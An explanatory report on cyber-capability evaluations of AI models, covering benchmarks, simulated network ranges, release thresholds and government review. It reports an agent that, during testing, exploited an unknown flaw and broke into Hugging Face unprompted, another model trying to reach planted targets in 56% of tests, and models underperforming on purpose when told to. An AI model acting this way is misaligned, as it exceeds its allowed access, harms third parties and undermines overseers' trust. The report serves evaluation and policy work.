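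Competition challenges are written to be interesting puzzles, so they can test skills that an intruder looking for an easy way in doesn't need. Cryptography is the largest category in Cybench, for example, but an intruder who finds a password in an exposed file has no reason to attack a cipher. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. A model that fails every hard competition challenge may still be able to break in by such means.

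Intruders also benefit from being able to choose their targets, so a model with a low benchmark score can still be dangerous. A model that could break into only 1% of companies would score 1% on a benchmark made up of typical companies, but a criminal who ran it against 5,000 of them would expect about 50 break-ins.

Testers also start each attempt from a clean copy of the target, while real systems may still have traces of an earlier break-in. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, describes one model that saved time and money by building on progress another model had already made. RAND warns that systems only partly repaired after an attack could be vulnerable in the same way.

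Tight token or time limits cut off attempts that a patient attacker would continue, and rules against looking up published exploits take away help that a real attacker would have.

### Adding an opponent

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) included defenders in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. They wrote ten attack-defence challenges in which two AI teams received identical servers. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, and a match lasted 20 minutes. A flag that the attacker could read from an ordinary account was worth 100 points, and one that required full control of the server was worth 200. The scoring program checked every 60 seconds that each team's services still worked.

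A team earned 13 points for each round in which its services stayed up, and lost points if they failed. If every check counted as a round, a team that kept its services running throughout the match earned 260 points, nearly as much as the 300 for capturing both flags. A team could therefore lose if it attacked well but neglected its own server.

GPT-5 won 40% of its matches, tied 40% and lost 20%. A model called alias1, from the researchers' own company, won 25%, tied 45% and lost 30%. On Cybench, alias1 had been ahead, with 31% to GPT-5's 28%. The order may have changed because the matches also reward defence. It may also be chance, since the gap on Cybench was only about one challenge and ten servers don't allow for many matches.

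Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion that doesn't follow from the numbers. They contrast scores of about 70% on security knowledge with "success" of 20–40% in the matches, and call this a substantial degradation. But a win rate depends on the opponent. In a closed tournament where 45% of matches end in a tie, the teams' win rates must average 27.5%, whether they are all strong or all weak.

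The matches added two features of real attacks, an opponent and a penalty for neglecting defence, but most of the other differences remained. The servers were small, the researchers had planted the flaws, and nobody had to stay hidden for longer than 20 minutes.

### Real flaws in real software

CyberGym replaces invented targets with programs that people use. Its flaws come from 188 large software projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). A model therefore has to navigate far more code than a competition author would write. The model is still told that a flaw exists, and it can stop once the program crashes. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions given to the model are too vague to identify the flaw.

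*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) required models to turn a crash into a working attack and capture a flag for each of 898 software flaws. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model made one attempt per flaw, with a two-hour limit.

An attack counted only if it produced a correct flag and reviewing models confirmed that it had used the supplied flaw. On 58 cases that two researchers had labelled by hand, one reviewing model's verdicts matched all the labels and the other's matched 56.

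In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off some standard defences, including one that places a program's code and data at random positions in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. They then switched the defences back on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Flags captured | Supplied flaw used | Supplied flaw used, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
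| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.6, which had matched Mythos Preview on Cybench, succeeded on fewer than 2% of these flaws, against 17% for Mythos Preview. These percentages slightly understate both models' ability, because some of the flaws have no known exploit and some may be impossible to exploit. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% would allow an attack with the defences off. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

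The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's successful attacks and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Some of those attacks might have failed on a second attempt anyway, so these percentages may slightly overstate the defences' effect. In the case that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, GPT-5.4 turned a crash that occurred only in a developer version of Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack on the ordinary version. It could no longer do so with the defences back on. Since most up-to-date software runs with such defences, the last column is the closest of the three to real conditions.

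The strict score understates the danger in another respect, because it excludes flags captured through flaws other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags this way, and Mythos Preview captured 69. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it abandoned the supplied flaw as unworkable and searched the program for a new one. A tester comparing models has good reason to exclude these attacks, but they would serve an intruder equally well. Wang and colleagues point out that models may have prior knowledge of flaws in older versions of software, so some of the 159 captures may not have involved new discoveries.

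The limit of two hours per flaw also held back the stronger model, Mythos Preview. When both models had six hours, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

Newer models do much better on some of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. But noze's commentary on the release, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. Either way, the 39.0% score is the better guide to attacks on software whose owners install updates promptly.

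ExploitGym and CyberGym both give models the source code and a starting point. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* instead tested each model on 100 private web targets with no source code or hints. Each target had four stages, and a model had to prove all four to solve the target. Claude Opus 5 came first with 22 targets solved, though it proved 178 of the 400 stages. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Flash, which scored 95.1 on CyberGym, solved six. BB Arena sells practice targets for training AI, so it benefits if models appear to need more practice. Its ranking also leaves out the strongest models, including Mythos and Astra.

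### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can link many steps into one attack, but not every range is a hard test. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 60% of the challenges on ten small ranges, more than twice the share it solved on Cybench. AISI's ranges are much longer.

The Last Ones is a simulated company network in which a model must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues describe nine milestones along the way, including stealing login details, moving between computers and working out how a program functions. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. The model starts with access to the network, so the simulation doesn't test whether it could get in from outside, for example by deceiving an employee.

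In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It didn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computing part of that range, so the failure wasn't evidence of weakness with industrial systems. A newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower a few weeks later.

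| Reported | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
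| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. Both ranges had planted weaknesses and no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

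Unlike challenges with planted weaknesses, the Zero Energy test uses a company network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for cyber defence, reviewed the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that building and securing the network took five months.

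Without a planted route, a failure would have been hard to interpret because the network might have had no way in, but a success shows that the model found one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

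The five-hour figure in Constantin's headline comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. That model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model internal access AISI had not intended. Real networks can contain mistakes of this kind too, but the error weakens the claim that the models beat the design the reviewers had approved.

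All 12 runs also used the same simulated company, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 76% to 100% for its success rate on that network, but one company is too small a sample to estimate the share of companies the model could break into.

Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had no success against "fully hardened" ones. This conclusion is more cautious than AISI's but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because the two organisations tested different targets and nobody has defined how many protections a system needs to count as hardened.

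### What challenge scores did and didn't predict

An attack on a network consists partly of steps that resemble CTF challenges, so a model that can't do those steps is unlikely to finish the attack. Models began to solve AISI's expert-level challenges during the year before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. This order counts against the view, sometimes held by sceptics, that CTF scores are just results from a game.

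Another case occurred outside the simulations in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym with safeguards off and internet access limited. According to Decipher, an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited a previously unknown flaw in the system that supplied its software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had planted this route or chosen the target for the agent.

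But no one could tell from a high challenge score when a model would succeed on the ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 87% of its Cybench attempts in Kassianik and colleagues' second test but failed every run on Zero Energy. Newer models have also improved at programming and at long tasks in general, so a model's release date might have predicted the range results about as well as its CTF score did.

Low scores can understate a model's ability when token limits are tight. On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in its time-horizon tests, and still expected scores to keep rising with more. Low scores can also go out of date quickly. Models almost never succeeded on a set of hard tasks from Irregular, but AISI reports that the success rate later rose to roughly 60%.

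### Capability, use and damage

Even a perfect test of capability would not measure harm, because harm also requires someone to want to carry out an attack, get access to the model and use it against a victim whose defences fail. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to separate capability from use.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, so Epoch AI treats the gain in that skill as well established but is less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

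The main evidence for better flaw-finding was a surge in discoveries. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, but it had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

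So the number of discoveries reflects how much people used the model as well as what it could do. These users were defenders, and they produced a list of things to repair. The same ability would have had a different effect if criminals had used it, and no one could use a benchmark score to distinguish the two cases.

Sceptics of Mythos pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. That comparison is limited, because some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview and others from benchmarks that were nearly saturated. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about capability, because safeguards affect what people can do with a model. GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned the filters back on, the filters blocked the model before it used a single tool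 in 88.2% of tasks, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The filtered test used ordinary instructions, so it doesn't show how well the filters would hold up against someone trying to get around them.

Evidence of criminal use came later. In September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

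The attackers used software designed for authorised security testing, in which AI agents run common hacking tools. They paired it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. But the agents worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

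The AI attacks were real and increasing, but they didn't depend on the rare skills that ExploitGym or an expert-level challenge measures. A cheap model that would score poorly on either could still put at risk an organisation that had left a key exposed, and the price of running an agent may have mattered more than the highest score any model had reached.

The damage is harder to establish. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. Martin says Artex, one of the tools, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. Neither account totals the victims or losses, or estimates how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. The NCSC said established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

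The NCSC also found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that this may change if future tools put more emphasis on stealth. Organisations can report only the attacks they notice, so if some attackers were already using AI more quietly, their intrusions would be the most likely to be missing from the NCSC's account.

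## How developers and governments use the scores

Developers use cyber test results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and who gets the full version. Governments use them to decide which models to inspect, and to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download a model with similar skills. Capture-the-flag scores are now mainly a first check for the strongest models, because those models solve nearly all the challenges in the older benchmarks.

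### Thresholds and the tests behind them

OpenAI assigns models to capability levels under its Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical, the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

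A CTF score can't show that a model meets either condition, because the targets are small and their weaknesses are usually planted. But a rising score can be a sign that a model is getting closer. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate on CTF challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and that the company was preparing for models at the High level. The following February, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High.

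Google DeepMind also defines critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them, so that it can test a model more closely and prepare safeguards before the model reaches a critical level. Its early-warning tests have included CTF challenges.

A saturated benchmark can contribute little to a release decision. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both had perfect scores on Cybench, yet Anthropic made Opus 4.6 available to the public and gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The two models differed in tests on real software, such as ExploitGym. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic bases its comparison with earlier models on ExploitGym and three other such tests.

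Anthropic also decides what each group of users may do. *Section 3*, a digest of the cyber part of the Mythos Preview system card, distinguishes "high risk dual use", such as writing exploits, from a milder category that includes looking for flaws. Anthropic's automatic filters did not block trusted defenders' requests in either category. For public models with strong cyber skills, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual use. The forum commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Fable is the same model as Mythos with filters added. A Mythos score therefore describes what approved users can get from the model, and Fable users can probably get less.

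### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

A failed test is weak grounds for ruling out a capability unless the developer tried hard to make the model succeed. The model may have refused, as Claude Fable 5 did on every Cybench attempt in Kassianik and colleagues' test, or it may have lacked good tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised success rates on a programming benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. AISI also found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though it had seen no evidence of them doing this unprompted.

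The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model fails 50 independent attempts at a challenge. If its true success rate were 5.8%, it would still fail all 50 about 5% of the time, so the tester can't confidently rule out a rate that high. An attacker who could make 100 attempts at that rate would have a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Result | What it supports | What the tester should do next |
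|---|---|---|
| Fails easy challenges after serious effort | The model probably can't carry out attacks that need those skills | Test again when the model or its tools improve |
| Solves easy challenges but fails hard ones | Little either way | Add attempts, tokens and better tools |
| Solves hard challenges | The tester can no longer rule out a dangerous capability | Test on real software and whole networks |

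The first row depends on choosing easy challenges that test skills attackers need, and cryptography puzzles often don't test those. People are most likely to misread the second row, because a low score on expert-level challenges can look like evidence of safety. But in autumn 2026, attackers were already using cheap models for work that needed no expert skills.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made an unusually strong attempt to rule out High capability in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues gave the model extra CTF training, but it still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The reasoning is sound if OpenAI rated o3 correctly and if no attacker could train gpt-oss much better than OpenAI did. The second condition becomes less reliable over time because training methods improve and nobody can recall the released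 weights.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

Before it had established whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI moved testing into more isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter rules. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including in training and testing, so that staff could interrupt dangerous actions.

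By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which is built from known browser flaws. OpenAI was worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored much lower on this version, but during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

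Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. For the browser, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. For the operating system, it combined several previously unknown flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical and released it two days later with stronger protections.

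This evidence comes much closer to meeting the definition than any CTF score, but it doesn't fully meet it. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how much guidance the experts gave. No attack on a fully hardened target succeeded in Irregular's tests, which is a reason for doubt, but AISI's later Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view.

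The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If OpenAI was wrong to call Astra Critical, some legitimate users faced unnecessary restrictions, whereas wrongly keeping the model at High might have released a powerful attack tool with weaker protections.

Because of the classification, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and limited who could use it for advanced security work. In a test of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it didn't refuse are a reason to have other safeguards, such as filters outside the model and account monitoring. Access for advanced security work was at first limited to a small group of testers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The published cyber scores are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access,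 so they overstate what an ordinary user could do with it.

A model's behavior while looking for a flag can matter to a release decision even if it never finds one. OpenAI also needed to know whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative, as an agent had done to Hugging Face in July, so it added tempting targets to the infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

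### How far open-weight models lag

The safeguards on Astra and Fable work because the developers control access to the models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it privately and train it to stop refusing requests. The lag between closed and open models therefore gives defenders time to prepare, and governments want to know how long that lag is.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. It used 70 of the institute's 96 narrow tasks so it could include older results.

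| Level | Tasks | Experience a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | A technical background but little security experience |
| Apprentice | 25 | About 1–3 years |
| Practitioner | 19 | 3–10 years |
| Expert | 8 | More than 10 years |

Each model made five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For each open model, AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

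The open models compared less well on a simulated network. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Based on both kinds of test, AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models even when it came out.

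AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks, partly because it has many more of them than ranges. A score on a range is also harder to interpret. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked a skill that the next step required or lost track of a long plan. Because the steps come in order, a model that gets stuck on one can't attempt the later ones, whereas failing one of the 70 narrow tasks doesn't affect the rest.

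The narrow comparison has limits too. More than 60% of the tasks are at the two easier levels, where strong models may differ little, and only eight are expert tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Refusals caused little trouble, since V4-Pro refused only a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past this by asking again.

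The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, so actual costs may differ. For an attacker with many possible targets, a price 45 times lower could matter more than a few months' difference in skill.

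If the lag behind closed models stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open model would match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between August and November. AISI warned against this kind of projection because it had measured how quickly open models caught up with the closed models of early 2026, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance over those.

### The classified US benchmark

The US government has its own, mostly secret process for judging models' cyber skills. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking these skills, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of military networks, decides which models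 qualify.

The second was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out a compulsory licence. But developers can't opt out of the assessment itself, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, and officials may or may not tell them the result.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official's statement doesn't establish that the classified benchmarks, which had the same deadline, were ready. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all commercial models, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)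 notes that his statement did not show the pre-release programme was fully operating.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from leaks. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, so the results better reflect what users will get, but companies have less time to fix a problem.

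Excluding open models from the pre-release review is hard to reconcile with AISI's findings. An open model that matched the skill of a covered closed model a few months later would not be reviewed, even though its developer could not add safeguards after release.

The classified process also has to deal with saturated benchmarks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-based security testing, as calling public cyber benchmarks "useless" after his agents beat all of them within four weeks. The benchmarks still identify weaker models, so "useless" is too strong. But a threshold meant to pick out the most capable models would need harder tests, and nobody outside the process can tell whether the government has them.

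CAISI, another US agency, had been more open. It audited its own tests for shortcuts and had agreements to test models from five leading developers before release. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House that month to ask that CAISI resume publishing. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that the agency's published comparisons had shown how Chinese models measured up to American ones.

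### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing challenges and complete records of attempts lets other people tell clean solves from shortcuts and find mistakes, as they did in InterCode-CTF and CyberGym. But it also gives future models the answers, and the records of the best attempts can be dangerous. When OpenAI announced Astra's results, it was still reporting the two unknown browser flaws to the software's maintainers, and a full transcript would have shown attackers how to exploit them.

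Testers can publish details of their tests without releasing the tasks. AISI's July comparison gives the number of tasks at each level, the attempts, the token limit and the costs, so readers can see what AISI measured and where the estimate is weak. Testers can also publish tasks after retiring them, and records after the software's maintainers have fixed the flaws they describe.

The US government keeps much more of its process secret, including the threshold. This has some justification, since a developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, but it also makes it hard for developers to plan. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework includes or which partners get early access. The advocacy group Protect Democracy, which sued for the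 document, argues that an administration could use hidden rules to favour some companies and punish others. In September the group obtained 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance blacked out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres take no money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities where they could examine the tasks and results without making them public. The extra review would take time, and the framework gives the government at most 30 days with each model.
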